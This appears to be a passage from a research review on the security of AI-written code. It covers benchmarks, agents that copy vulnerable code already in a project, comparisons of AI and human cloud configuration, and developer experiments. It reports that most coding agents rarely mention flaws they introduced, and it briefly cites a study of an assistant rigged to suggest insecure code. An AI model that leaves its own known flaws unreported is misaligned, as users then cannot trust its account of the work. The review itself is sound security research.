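| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 56% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 58% | 43% |

The secure-pass rate rose by ten points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5. It would have risen by between six and seven points even if the newer model's working programs had been no more secure than the older one's, because more of its programs worked. Google's Gemini models show the same pattern. The improvement over GPT-4o, an older model, is larger on both measures.

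There is little newer evidence on working programs alone. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (October 2026) reported a rerun of BaxBench with 28 programs in each of three set-ups, a much narrower test than the original 392 tasks. Without any reminder about security, 51 of the 73 working programs (70%) survived the benchmark's attacks, compared with about half in the original study.

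Coding agents, which can run and test their own programs, also often fail to produce secure, working applications. Von Arx and colleagues tested GPT-5 in Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code on BaxBench, and told both to test the security of their code. Compared with a single attempt that included a general security reminder, GPT-5's secure-pass rate rose from 52% to 59%, while Claude's fell from 70% to 54%.

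For its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, Veracode, which sells code scanners, gave more than 100 models 80 short coding tasks and ran its static scanner on the results. The scanner found a flaw in 45% of them. Newer models more often wrote code that ran, but their security results were no better than those of older models.

This is compatible with the gains on other benchmarks, partly because of the product above. Veracode's figure is more like the middle column, which has moved slowly, than the secure-pass rate. Another reason is the choice of flaws. The tasks cover SQL injection, cross-site scripting, weak encryption and log injection, in which an attacker writes false entries into a program's records. Models failed more than 85% of the tasks on cross-site scripting and log injection and passed most of the others, so the average will barely move unless they improve on those two flaws.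 None of the tasks cover authorization, so even learning to write perfect access rules would not change a model's Veracode score.

In a short task, neither the model nor the scanner has access to the rest of the application, which may already clean the input, so some of the reported flaws might be harmless in a finished product. A scanner can also miss flaws that an attack would find. In a master's thesis, *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends*, Khan (2026) tested backends from three models with scanners and then by hand. The scanners mainly reported configuration problems, while the manual tests found logic errors, such as letting users set fields they should not be able to change. DeepSeek V3.2's programs built most reliably, but it wrote the most vulnerable code, including backends that let one user reach another's data. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble producing valid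 code but chose safer designs. The thesis covers only five tasks, so the ranking may not hold for other tasks.

### When the project already contains insecure code

A benchmark usually starts from an empty folder or a fixed project, but an agent on a real project reads the surrounding code and might copy its security flaws. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing only the security of the surrounding code.

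The researchers took 24 AutoBaxBench scenarios in four frameworks, which gives 96 tasks. Fourteen of the scenarios test authorization and 16 test the protection of credentials. In each task, an agent had to write a new application. The researchers ran each task with up to five secure applications already in the folder, with up to five insecure ones, and with none. The new application did not need the existing ones, and the prompt did not mention them. The researchers made a secure and an insecure version of every existing application and checked that both worked. The three agents were Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, Claude Code running GLM 5.3 (a model from the Chinese company Z.ai), and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. Each attempted every task three times.

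Insecure neighbours lowered the secure-pass rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with no neighbours. The drop ranged from 2.1 points for Opus 5 to 4.5 for GLM 5.3. Secure neighbours raised the rate by an average of 4.4 points. GLM 5.3 gained only 1.4 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained 9.0. GPT-5.6 Sol also had the largest gap between secure and insecure neighbours, at 12.5 points.

These effects are small. Each agent made 288 attempts per condition, and if those attempts were independent, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two scores by about four points. Using the same tasks in every condition reduces that noise, but the result for any single agent is still weak evidence. The overall pattern is more convincing. All three agents' scores moved in the expected direction both times, and in a variant that told the agents to follow the existing style, five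 neighbours had a larger effect than one. The effect mostly disappeared when the neighbours' flaws could not occur in the new application, so the agents were evidently copying particular habits rather than becoming careless around insecure code in general. In tests of one flaw at a time, the three that spread most were weak protection of credentials, cross-site scripting, and a flaw that lets strangers read files outside the intended folder; authorization flaws were not among them.

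Sun and colleagues also varied the prompt:

| Addition to the prompt | Effect in the backend tasks |
|---|---|
| Follow the structure and style of the existing services | Strengthened both effects; GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighbours doubled to 9.0 points |
| Be careful with existing code and don't bring in its bugs | Removed the loss for Opus 5, reduced it for GLM 5.3 and made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol; secure neighbours helped less than under the style instruction |
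| Follow best practices for security | Raised the secure-pass rate substantially even without neighbours; reduced the loss from insecure neighbours but did not remove it |

The warning to be careful made agents rely less on all existing code, but it did not help them tell good code from bad. The general security reminder was more useful because it improved the agents' code regardless of the code around it. With that reminder, secure surrounding code added little or no further benefit.

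In a second experiment, agents filled in missing functions in real C and C++ projects, where a mistake would cause a memory error. Code elsewhere in the project had a far larger effect than in the first experiment. Across five models, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when similar code in the project was insecure than when it was secure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 91% to 42%. The researchers suggest that the effect was larger because the agents had to study the surrounding code to complete these tasks, whereas they could ignore a neighbouring web application.

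The agents often had the knowledge to avoid the flaw. Sun and colleagues took vulnerable C and C++ solutions by three of the models and asked the agent that had written each solution whether it contained any bugs. The agent identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. The researchers did not ask about sound code, so this figure does not show how often agents would report bugs that were not there. In a separate conversation, they asked why the agent had written the code that way, and in 76.5% of cases it said it had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. Such explanations may not describe how the model produced the code, but here they agree with the experiment. The agents rarely mentioned the flaw unprompted. Opus 5.5 did so in its final message for 11.8% of vulnerable solutions and Opus 5 for 5.9%, while the other three models never did.

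In a project that already has bad defaults, each new feature may repeat them. Suppose the club's database has a policy on `profiles` whose condition is `true`, and the treasurer asks an agent to add a `payments` table. The agent will probably read the existing tables first to see how the site stores its data, and the policy it finds there looks like the project's convention. How likely it is to copy that policy is unknown. The neighbouring web applications in the first experiment had a small effect, but the agents did not need them, whereas an agent adding a table depends on the existing code. The agents in the second experiment also depended on existing code, and there the effect was large, but that code was C and C++ and involved a different kind of flaw.

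If agents do copy existing rules, they can repeat one bad access policy many times. Telling an agent to match the existing style is therefore safe only if the existing access rules are sound. Sun and colleagues advise developers to repair known flaws before giving an agent new work. They also suggest a separate review after the agent has finished, since the agents found most of their own flaws when asked.

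## Tests of AI-written cloud configuration against a human baseline

Other researchers have tested the cloud settings that the web benchmarks omit, and one of them, Animesh Shaw, also compared AI-written settings with human-written ones.

### From a text file to a running system

Terraform reads an infrastructure-as-code file, compares it with what already exists and lists the changes it would make. Once someone approves the list, Terraform asks the provider to carry them out. It checks that the settings are valid, but not that they are safe. This firewall rule for a database server is valid, so Terraform creates it exactly as written:

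```hcl
resource "aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule" "database" {
  security_group_id = aws_security_group.database.id
  ip_protocol       = "tcp"
  from_port         = 5432
  to_port           = 5432
  cidr_ipv4         = "0.0.0.0/0"
}
```

The last setting lets any address on the internet connect to port 5432, which PostgreSQL normally uses. The closed form replaces that line so that only the application's own web servers can connect:

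```hcl
  referenced_security_group_id = aws_security_group.web.id
```

The website works equally well with either line, so ordinary testing misses the open rule, just as it missed the club's open `profiles` table. The rule exposes the data only if the database also has a public address. Even then, a stranger needs a password unless the database requires none, as with many of the open MongoDB databases.

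A mistake in the file also tends to persist. If an administrator narrows the rule in the console, the next Terraform run normally widens it again, because the file still contains the open version. Teams often build several systems from one file, and each copy gets the same rule. But a static scanner can check the file before any resources exist. Hase, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code*, recommend such checks even for test systems, because public clouds typically offer no isolated place to test a configuration.

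### Security smells in files that people wrote

A security smell is a recurring pattern that hints at a weakness. *IntelliSA* (2026) distinguishes a smell, which indicates a risk but not how anyone would exploit it, from a vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker can use. Common smells include passwords written into the file, administrator rights by default, and unencrypted web traffic. Another is a program that listens on the address 0.0.0.0, which can allow connections from every possible network, according to *GLITCH* (Saavedra and Ferreira, 2022). Even a comment such as "TODO: fix this" counts as a smell, since it may point an attacker to a known problem.

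Human-written configuration scripts contain many security smells. For *The Seven Sins* (2019), Rahman, Parnin and Williams identified seven types of smell by reading 1,726 scripts. They then built a scanner and ran it on 15,232 scripts for Puppet, a tool that configures servers. It reported 21,201 smells, about 1.4 per script, including 1,326 hard-coded passwords. A follow-up, *Security Smells in Ansible and Chef Scripts* (2019), found 46,600 smells in 50,323 scripts for two similar tools, including 7,849 hard-coded passwords. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) cites a survey that found administrator rights by default in 84.5% of Terraform repositories.

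We can learn little from finding security smells in AI-written configuration files unless we compare them with human-written ones. Assistants are also trained on public code, which probably includes many such human-written files.

### Shaw's comparison with 634 human files

In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) gave nine models 100 deployment tasks. Sixty were simple, usually a single service such as a storage bucket, and 40 were whole systems with networks, databases and user permissions. Claude Opus 4.6 ran in three reasoning modes and GPT-5 in two, for a total of 12 configurations. The other models ranged from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to small open models such as Microsoft's Phi-3. Each configuration received one request per task, with standing instructions to act as a senior cloud engineer and write production-ready code. The instructions did not mention security. Four responses exceeded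 the output limit, which left 1,196 files.

Shaw ran three scanners, Checkov, Trivy and KICS, on these files and on 634 human-written templates from three public repositories. The scanners reported 38,803 findings in the AI-written files. Shaw compared the two groups by vulnerability density, the total number of findings from all three scanners per declared resource. The scanners overlap, so one mistake can count several times. In the sample rows of Shaw's data set, *GenIaC SecBench*, for example, both Checkov and KICS flag network rules that allow remote-desktop connections from anywhere. This double counting affects the human-written files too.

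Density depends strongly on file size. The human files had 4.51 findings per resource when they declared one resource and 1.10 when they declared twenty or more. Part of the reason may be that Terraform can treat a bucket's encryption, logging and public-access block as separate resources. Suppose a file declares only a bucket and has six findings, a density of 6. Adding the public-access block removes one finding and adds one resource, so the density drops to 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5, although the engineer has fixed only one of the six problems.

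A writer who matched the human average at every file size would therefore score about four times as high by writing only single-resource files as by writing only large ones. The human files in Shaw's study declared 5.31 resources on average, while the AI-written files declared about 3 for simple tasks and about 50 for complex ones. Without matching for file size, Claude Opus 4.6 has a median density of 4.00 on simple tasks and 0.68 on complex ones, compared with a human median of 1.00. The model therefore looks much worse than people on simple tasks and somewhat better on complex ones.

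Shaw therefore compared AI-written files only with human files of similar size:

| Resources in the file | AI density ÷ human density |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 3–5 | 2.3 |
| 6–10 | 1.8 |
| 11–20 | 2.3 |
| over 20 | 1.4 (may be chance) |

Averaged across the size groups, every configuration had 3.21 to 3.87 times the human density. Because this range is narrow, Shaw argues that switching models would not help much and that the cause is probably the public code all the models were trained on. Shaw also notes that the gap is widest in the shortest files, which reviewers are least likely to read carefully.

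### How much of the gap is real

The average ratio of about 3.5 depends heavily on the single-resource files, because the ratio is 2.4 or lower in every other size group. Shaw's resource counts are also least reliable for these files. The counting program found an average of 0.90 resources in AI-written CloudFormation files and 1.15 in files for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs in containers. Shaw warns that these counts are too low. If a CloudFormation file declares five resources and the program counts one, the file goes into the single-resource group with five times its true density.

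Shaw's other figures suggest that this matters a great deal. A ratio of 4.9 implies that AI-written files in the single-resource group had about 22 findings per resource. The AI-written Kubernetes and CloudFormation files averaged 29 and 19, but the Terraform files, which the program counted more reliably, averaged only 4.6, compared with 2.75 for human-written Terraform files. This comparison doesn't adjust for file size, but the AI-written Terraform files were generally larger, which should have lowered their density. The AI-written files therefore probably had more findings than the human-written ones for the same amount of infrastructure, but the gap may be closer to twofold than to the three or four times in Shaw's headline result.

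A second problem is that some prompts asked for an insecure state, such as a server with an "open SSH port" (SSH is used to log in remotely). When a model complies with such a prompt, the resulting finding doesn't measure what the model does by default. Shaw wrote in the first version of the paper that the prompts described only what the system should do. Lokesh Chauhan, an outside researcher, checked the published data and found that most of the prompts also specified how secure the system should be. Shaw confirmed the error and reclassified the prompts: 52 asked for an insecure state, 33 for a protective one, and only 15 for a function alone. Chauhan's own rules gave 49, 41 and 10. The table shows the size-matched ratio of AI to human density under each classification.

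| What the prompt asked for | Shaw's classification | Chauhan's classification |
|---|---|---|
| An insecure state | 3.72 | 3.73 |
| A protective state | 2.39 | 3.38 |
| A function only | 4.01 | 2.50 |
| All prompts | 3.50 | 3.50 |

Even without the prompts that asked for an insecure state, every configuration still has at least 2.4 times the human density under both classifications, although these ratios have the same counting error. Files for prompts that requested protection also had more findings than human files, perhaps because a request for "a private bucket" addresses only one or two of the many things that scanners check.

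Only the function-only prompts can show whether a model's defaults are insecure, because they don't mention security. These prompts produced 149 files under Shaw's classification and 103 under Chauhan's, across 12 configurations. Reclassifying a few prompts changes the result from 4.01 to 2.50, so Shaw makes no claim about the models' defaults and recommends designing a new set of prompts to test them.

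The human files are also a weak control because nobody wrote them for Shaw's tasks, and many are curated examples rather than configuration from live systems. Maintainers may have already scanned these examples, which would make human-written configuration look more secure than it usually is. But the examples may also leave out protections to keep the files short, which would make it look less secure. Shaw does not know which effect is larger.

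Many of the findings have little to do with exposure. The sample rows in *GenIaC SecBench* include buckets without event notifications, databases without performance monitoring, and buckets that are not replicated to a second region. They also include far more serious problems, such as network rules that allow remote-desktop connections from anywhere. Trivy and KICS rated 18% of their findings in the AI-written files as high or critical and half as low or informational. The free version of Checkov gives no severity ratings. The density ratios combine all findings, so they do not show that models open ports or buckets to the public three times as often as people do.

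Scanners also make mistakes. *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners* (2026) tested ten scanners on Kubernetes files with known problems. KICS and Trivy detected just over half of the problems, and Checkov detected 38%. None of the ten identified more than half of the faulty network policies.

Many of the AI-written files would not have deployed. Only 27–35% of the files from the larger commercial models passed a check that their settings were valid for the provider. A coding agent would see the error messages and try again, but Shaw's single requests did not allow this. When Hase and colleagues returned such errors to the model up to five times, some recent models reached 80–90% even on complex tasks. Nobody knows whether the extra attempts would also change the number of security findings.

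### Extended thinking and prompted reasoning

Shaw also tested whether reasoning before writing makes the configuration safer. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the same tasks in three ways: normally, with an added instruction to reason step by step, and with Anthropic's extended-thinking mode, which lets the model generate reasoning text before it answers. This comparison avoids most of the problems with the human baseline because it uses one model and the same task prompts throughout.

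On the 60 simple tasks, extended thinking reduced vulnerability density by 13.2% compared with the normal mode and by 12.0% compared with the step-by-step instruction. The instruction alone changed density by 1.3%, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The pattern was similar on the complex tasks, but there were about half as many pairs of files, so the differences could be due to chance. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had 10.2% lower density on simple tasks and 2.0% higher density on complex ones, but neither difference was statistically significant.

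The model did little reasoning in the extended mode, with a median of 29 tokens (word fragments) in simple tasks, where the whole answer ran to about 900, and 151 in complex tasks, where it ran to about 18,500. More reasoning might have a larger effect, but Shaw did not force the model to do more. The mode also requires a higher temperature setting, which makes the output more random, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. Even a true reduction of 13% would lower a ratio of 3.5 only to about 3.0.

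### What changes when the request mentions security

Three other studies from 2026 found, as Shaw did, that models seldom write configuration that passes a scanner's checks. Hase and colleagues gave 11 models 458 Terraform tasks and typically found 5 to 15 failed Checkov checks per file. About 70% of the failures were of low or informational severity, and none was critical. Newer models did not fail fewer checks. GPT-5 mini failed 3,925 checks and the older GPT-4o mini failed 3,056, partly because the scanner has more to check when a model declares more resources.

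Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) tested how much the prompt affects the security of generated configuration in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*. They gave seven models 17 tasks involving storage, encryption keys and networks on AWS. One version of each prompt did not mention security, another gave basic guidelines such as blocking public access, and a third listed the exact checks that the security scanners would run. Half of the prompts also included a secure example. Each model attempted every prompt five times, for a total of 3,570 runs.

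A file passed Trivy if it had no finding of medium severity or above, and passed Checkov only if it failed no checks. The table shows how many files passed out of 170 attempts at each level. Files that Terraform rejected as invalid could not pass.

| Model | Scanner | Security not mentioned | Basic guidelines | Exact checks listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Trivy | 4 | 102 | 124 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Checkov | 0 | 4 | 31 |
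| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Trivy | 5 | 78 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Checkov | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Trivy | 2 | 51 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4 | Checkov | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The basic guidelines greatly improved the Trivy results, so these models evidently could write the safer settings but rarely did so unprompted. The most detailed prompts improved Claude's results further but worsened GPT-5.4's, because GPT-5.4 added encrypted logs whose settings referred to one another in ways Trivy could not resolve. The four small open models hardly ever passed either scanner, whatever the prompt. One of them, WizardCoder, wrote valid Terraform in 78% of attempts but never passed Checkov.

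The Checkov results overstate the security risk. Files most often failed checks for event notifications on buckets, copies of buckets in a second region, and logs of network traffic. None of these failures gives outsiders access to data, and a private bucket can fail the first two checks. Vargas and colleagues add that earlier scans of human-written repositories often found the same failures. Their study has no human baseline, so the near-zero scores do not show that people would have done better.

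After seeing scanner reports on its files once, GPT-5.4 corrected enough of them to raise its Trivy pass rate from 17.7% to 61.4%. However, Alsaid and colleagues found that AI repairs often clear a warning without removing the weakness.

*Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari, 2026) reports much weaker results from asking for security. The researchers wrote 89 requests based on insecure scripts from GitHub and gave them to GPT-4o, through ChatGPT, and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They designed the requests to invite flaws, for example by asking for passwords protected with SHA1, an outdated method. Each model wrote a secure script for only 7% of the requests. The researchers then repeated the requests with the word "secure" added.

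| Result | ChatGPT | ChatGPT, asked for "secure" code | Gemini | Gemini, asked for "secure" code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure, no warning | 75% | 44% | 56% | 34% |
| Insecure, with a warning | 17% | about 39% | 37% | about 58% |
| Secure | 7% | 17% | 7% | 8% |

The figures of 44% and 34% understate the problem because they leave out insecure scripts that came with a warning. Counting these, about 83% of ChatGPT's scripts and 92% of Gemini's were still insecure even when the prompt explicitly asked for secure code. Asking for secure code mostly led to more warnings, which help engineers who read them, but a person who is vibe coding may never see them.

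Like the 40% figure for Copilot, these percentages don't describe ordinary work. Many of the requests asked for the flaw directly, and a model can't fully satisfy a request for both SHA1 and secure code. The two models were also old when the study appeared. Vargas and colleagues tested newer models on neutral tasks and named specific protections, such as encryption and a block on public access. Any of these differences could explain why their guidelines worked so much better than one general word. *GenSIaC* (2025) describes a different approach, which is to train models to write more secure configuration.

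Firouzi and colleagues also asked the two models to review insecure scripts from GitHub. When asked for a general security analysis, ChatGPT recognized the problem in 42% of the scripts and Gemini in 51%. Both found considerably more when the prompt told them to identify the tool, list its typical security smells and then look for each one.

### Agents and people working on the same projects

A fairer comparison would use agents and people working on the same project at the same time. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) studied 349,156 proposed changes to configuration files in public GitHub repositories. They sorted the changes by author, used a language model to classify most of them by what each change did, and checked the model's labels by hand.

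Of the changes with traces of an agent that was not openly credited, 14.2% widened someone's permissions, compared with 9.8% of changes by people and 9.5% of changes by openly credited agents. The labels are uncertain enough that the true rates for uncredited agents and people could be equal. A wider permission is also not necessarily a mistake, since a new service often needs access to something.

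Barrak and colleagues matched 2,645 agent changes to Terraform files on AWS with human changes from the same repository, usually made within days of each other. They looked for wasteful or poorly organized settings, such as oversized servers or a whole system defined in a single file. Agents introduced such a problem in 10.4% of their changes and people in 10.3%. Among changes that created new infrastructure, the rates were 39.4% for agents and 39.8% for people. The researchers conclude that these problems depend more on the task and the project's conventions than on who writes the change.

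These are not security problems, so the result does not contradict Shaw's. Some of the changes counted as human may contain AI-written code that left no trace, which would make the two groups look more alike. But researchers could use the same method to count public buckets and open firewall rules, without the invented tasks and showcase templates that make Shaw's comparison hard to interpret.

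## Experiments on developers: using an assistant and being trained in security

Barrak and colleagues had to infer who wrote each change from traces left in public repositories. In an experiment, researchers can decide at random which programmers get an assistant. The groups then differ only by chance in skill and care, so the assistant probably caused any clear difference in their code. Such experiments are usually small, because programmers are hard to recruit, and they use short exercises rather than deployed systems.

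### The two studies from 2022

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, about 85% of them students, up to two hours to solve short security-related problems. They randomly gave 33 of them access to Codex, an early OpenAI code model (not the current coding agent of the same name), and the other 14 had no access. Both groups could search the web. Two raters judged the answers to five of the problems.

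| Task | Language | Secure answers with assistant | Secure answers without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | Python | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | Python | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from one folder | Python | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database | JavaScript | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number as text | C | 21% | 14% |

The assistant often wrote working code that missed a rule a specialist would know. In the folder task, for example, its code checked that a file's path began with the permitted folder's name, but not whether the path led outside that folder.

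The evidence for an overall difference is weaker than Perry and colleagues suggest when they call it significant. Across all five tasks, and after adjusting for experience, using the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.28 to 1.02 times the odds without it, which just includes no effect (p = 0.056). No single task's effect in that analysis remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Their figures for the database task also conflict. In the text, 36% of assisted answers and 7% of unassisted ones allowed SQL injection, but in the results table the unassisted figure is 21%, and the gap between 36% and 21% could easily be chance.

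In *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues gave students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C. Half of them, chosen at random, saw suggestions from a smaller Codex model as they typed. Of the 105 who signed up, 58 submitted code. Three of the researchers read every submission without knowing which group had written it. They then tested whether the assisted group's rate of severe flaws per line was more than 10% higher than the other group's, a margin they took from medical trials. For functions that compiled, the data were good evidence against an increase that large (p = 0.04). For functions that also passed the basic tests, the assisted group's average rate was 22% lower, but the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

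The assisted students also finished more of the program. They wrote 204 functions that compiled, compared with 139 from an equal number of students in the other group. Severe flaws per function were about equal, at 2.2 and 2.1, so the assisted group's larger number of functions led to more severe flaws in total, 451 compared with 290.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Perry and colleagues found no clear effect on their own C task, and *Lost at C* tested only C. The assistant seemed to do the most harm when security depended on choosing a safe library or method, as in encryption, and people trusted its choice. The shopping-list task mostly required managing memory carefully, which the students found hard with or without help.

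The measures differ too. Perry and colleagues counted secure answers, while Sandoval and colleagues counted flaws per line, which favours wordier programs. Participants in both studies were mainly students, so differences between the groups explain little of the disagreement. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, find that comparisons of human and AI code contradict one another more generally, which they attribute partly to unequal tasks and instructions. With samples this small, chance could also account for much of the difference.

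### Professionals with newer assistants

Later experiments with professionals have not confirmed that assistants make code less secure. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, recruited 44 freelance Java programmers. Each did one task with GitHub Copilot, running GPT-4o, and another without it. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let an application read a user's Gmail inbox through OAuth, a standard for giving applications limited access to an account. The researchers told everyone that they would assess security.

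With Copilot, 20 of 22 programmers got the OAuth task working, compared with 10 of 22 without it. No solution to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot. Because every solution failed, this measure can't show whether Copilot helped or harmed security, but the counts of individual errors were also similar. *Lost at C* likewise found that using an assistant led to more working programs with much the same flaws.

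The connection task also shows how much defaults matter. Java's library checks a server's certificate (its proof of identity) against a trusted list unless the programmer overrides the check, and 41 of the 44 left it on. The library does not check that the certificate matches the server's name unless the programmer turns that check on, and nobody did.

The results of the largest of these experiments slightly favour the assistant. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), freelancers built part of a Python web application in which users register, log in, and add or delete links. One group used no AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one used the paid version. The table shows how many of the 138 working programs had each flaw.

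| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Poor checking of input | 83% | 90% | 78% |

In cross-site request forgery, another website makes a signed-in user's browser send a request that the user never intended. Programs written without AI avoided an average of 1.8 of the five flaws, compared with 2.1 for those written with free Gemini and 2.3 for those written with paid Gemini. These differences could be due to chance (p = 0.077). The apparent gains were mostly in password storage and SQL injection, a flaw that models also tend to avoid in benchmarks. Jost and colleagues do not say whether they assigned people at random, and they excluded 30 of the original 189 participants for using the wrong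 tools, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Vibe coding, or programming purely by conversation with a model, may be riskier than using an assistant for suggestions. In *The Vibe Shift in Software Engineering*, Aribe and Labastida (2026) had 15 professionals and 15 students program by hand, with Copilot, and by vibe coding. Vibe coding was 27% faster than working by hand, but the programs had more vulnerabilities. The researchers counted vulnerabilities with scanners, which miss many logic errors. Every participant knew Python and JavaScript, so the result does not show how someone without that knowledge, such as the sports club's treasurer, would have done.

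All these results may apply poorly to coding agents, because the participants usually wrote or selected much of the code themselves. Gemini users in Jost and colleagues' experiment reported adopting a little over half of its suggestions. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code in 41% of sessions. Claude Code and similar agents stopped to ask a clarifying question in only 3% of turns.

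### Few of the tasks involve access rules

No participant in these experiments had to write a row-level security policy, set a cloud permission or deploy an application. Among the early experiments, Perry and colleagues' folder task comes closest, since it involves restricting which files a program may open. The OAuth errors that Mousavi and colleagues scored were mostly badly stored secrets and missing protections in the sign-in exchange, not errors in rules about which user may read which data. Jost and colleagues did not score broken access control, though it was an obvious risk in their application, where one user might be able to delete another's links.

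*From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes an error closer to the club's mistake. Researchers watched 14 professional engineers each work with Gemini CLI, a coding agent. Six of them tried to build an endpoint that updates a user's profile. In one session, the agent wrote code that took the user's ID from the request, so anyone could edit another person's profile by sending that person's ID. The engineer spotted the error immediately. Only one other engineer among the 14 found a security problem that the task had not mentioned. The study had no control group, so it cannot show whether the engineers would have found more problems in code they had written themselves.

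### Confidence in insecure code

In Perry and colleagues' study, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure on every task than people without it did, although most of the assisted answers were less secure. Among people whose encryption was insecure, agreement that they had solved the task securely averaged 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. People who wrote secure answers trusted the assistant less. Distrust may have made them check more carefully, or they may already have known more.

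Later studies found that developers were overconfident both with and without assistants, but found much weaker signs that assistants add to the overconfidence. In Mousavi and colleagues' experiment, programmers recognized that their solution was insecure in eight of 44 cases without Copilot and three of 44 with it, but the effect was not statistically significant. Participants in Jost and colleagues' experiment rated the security of their work at 5.2 without AI and at 5.4 and 5.5 with the two versions of Gemini.

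### Security training and warnings

These experiments recorded which developers already had security training or experience, but none gave a security course to some developers and compared their code with that of untrained developers. In Perry and colleagues' data, people who had taken a security class had about twice the odds of a secure answer (p = 0.049), a difference about as large as the one between people with and without the assistant. Jost and colleagues found no such benefit. Participants with security experience, which included courses, avoided an average of 1.95 of the five flaws, compared with 2.20 for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

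Developers with more general programming experience did write more secure code in Jost and colleagues' experiment. One standard deviation more experience was associated with 23% higher odds of passing a security check according to their results table, but 43% according to their text. Neither study isolates the effect of security training, because people choose whether to take a course and those who do may already be more careful. Both studies recorded training only as a yes or no, so they also don't measure how long any benefit lasts.

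Developers who know about a flaw do not always prevent it. Jost and colleagues cite an earlier study of 20 students storing passwords, in which those who understood the security concepts did not always write secure code. None of the 14 engineers whom Bappy and colleagues observed mentioned security in their first prompt, though some had just described the relevant flaws in an interview. A quiz at the end of a course could therefore overstate the course's effect on code. *Exploring the Role of Security Experience and ChatGPT Usage Strategies* (2026) instead measured behaviour and found that about nine in ten participants with high security expertise, and about as many of the others, asked ChatGPT to write a particular protection, but this does not establish which group's code was safer.

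Reminders given during the work have somewhat more direct support. Bappy and colleagues describe an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which developers received doctored ChatGPT answers containing insecure code, such as MD5, an outdated method of protecting passwords. Many trusted the code, but security prompts and guidelines reduced how often they used it, though Bappy and colleagues do not say by how much. Such reminders address a real problem. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) tested 30 professionals and found that those given an assistant rigged to suggest insecure code were more likely to write it, according to Jost and colleagues' summary.

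*Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) identified 69 real conversations in which ChatGPT raised security without being asked. In 14 of them, the user followed up, for example by having it rewrite a database query to prevent SQL injection. Most of the mentions were general remarks with nothing specific to act on. Some users may also have fixed their code without replying, so 14 in 69 does not measure how often warnings work.

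### People who never read the code

Teaching people to recognize insecure code will not help a treasurer who never looks at it. Warning him that AI-written code can be risky may not help much either, since he may already know. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, from people who could not program to professionals. All groups were broadly aware of the risks, but their ability to check and correct the code depended on experience. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of 101 sources with first-hand accounts, found that people often skipped testing, trusted the code uncritically or left the checking to the AI. Both studies rely on what people reported and did not test the applications they built.

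A more useful course might teach him to ask for a security review, which requires no programming. Mousavi and colleagues tested this by adding one such request to the end of 38 saved Copilot conversations. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified encryption settings, but it never mentioned three of the protections missing from the OAuth programs, and someone who cannot read code has no way to tell what a review has missed.

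He could also learn a specific test, such as requesting the `profiles` table directly while signed out, or running Supabase's Security Advisor and acting on what it finds. None of these studies examined whether non-programmers can learn such a procedure or would still follow it months later when they asked the assistant for a new table.

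## AI-attributed code in public and company repositories

The experiments so far gave programmers short exercises. Researchers can also scan code that people chose to keep, because public hosts such as GitHub store millions of real projects with a record of every change. To compare AI-written with human-written code, they first have to tell the two apart, and the record often lacks some of the information needed to do so.

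### Traces that assistants leave

A project's history is a series of commits, each a saved set of changes with an author's name and a short message. Programmers often group commits into a pull request, a proposal that the project's maintainers can review and merge. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for the first four traces below. Other researchers search for comments in the code itself.

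| Trace | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Author account | A commit from Claude's own email address | Misses agents that commit under the programmer's name |
| Signature in the commit message | "Co-authored-by: Claude" | Users can turn it off or delete it |
| Tag on the author's name | "(aider)", added by the tool Aider | Few tools add one, and some people are named Claude |
| Configuration file | `CLAUDE.md` | Shows that a project set up an agent, not which lines it wrote |
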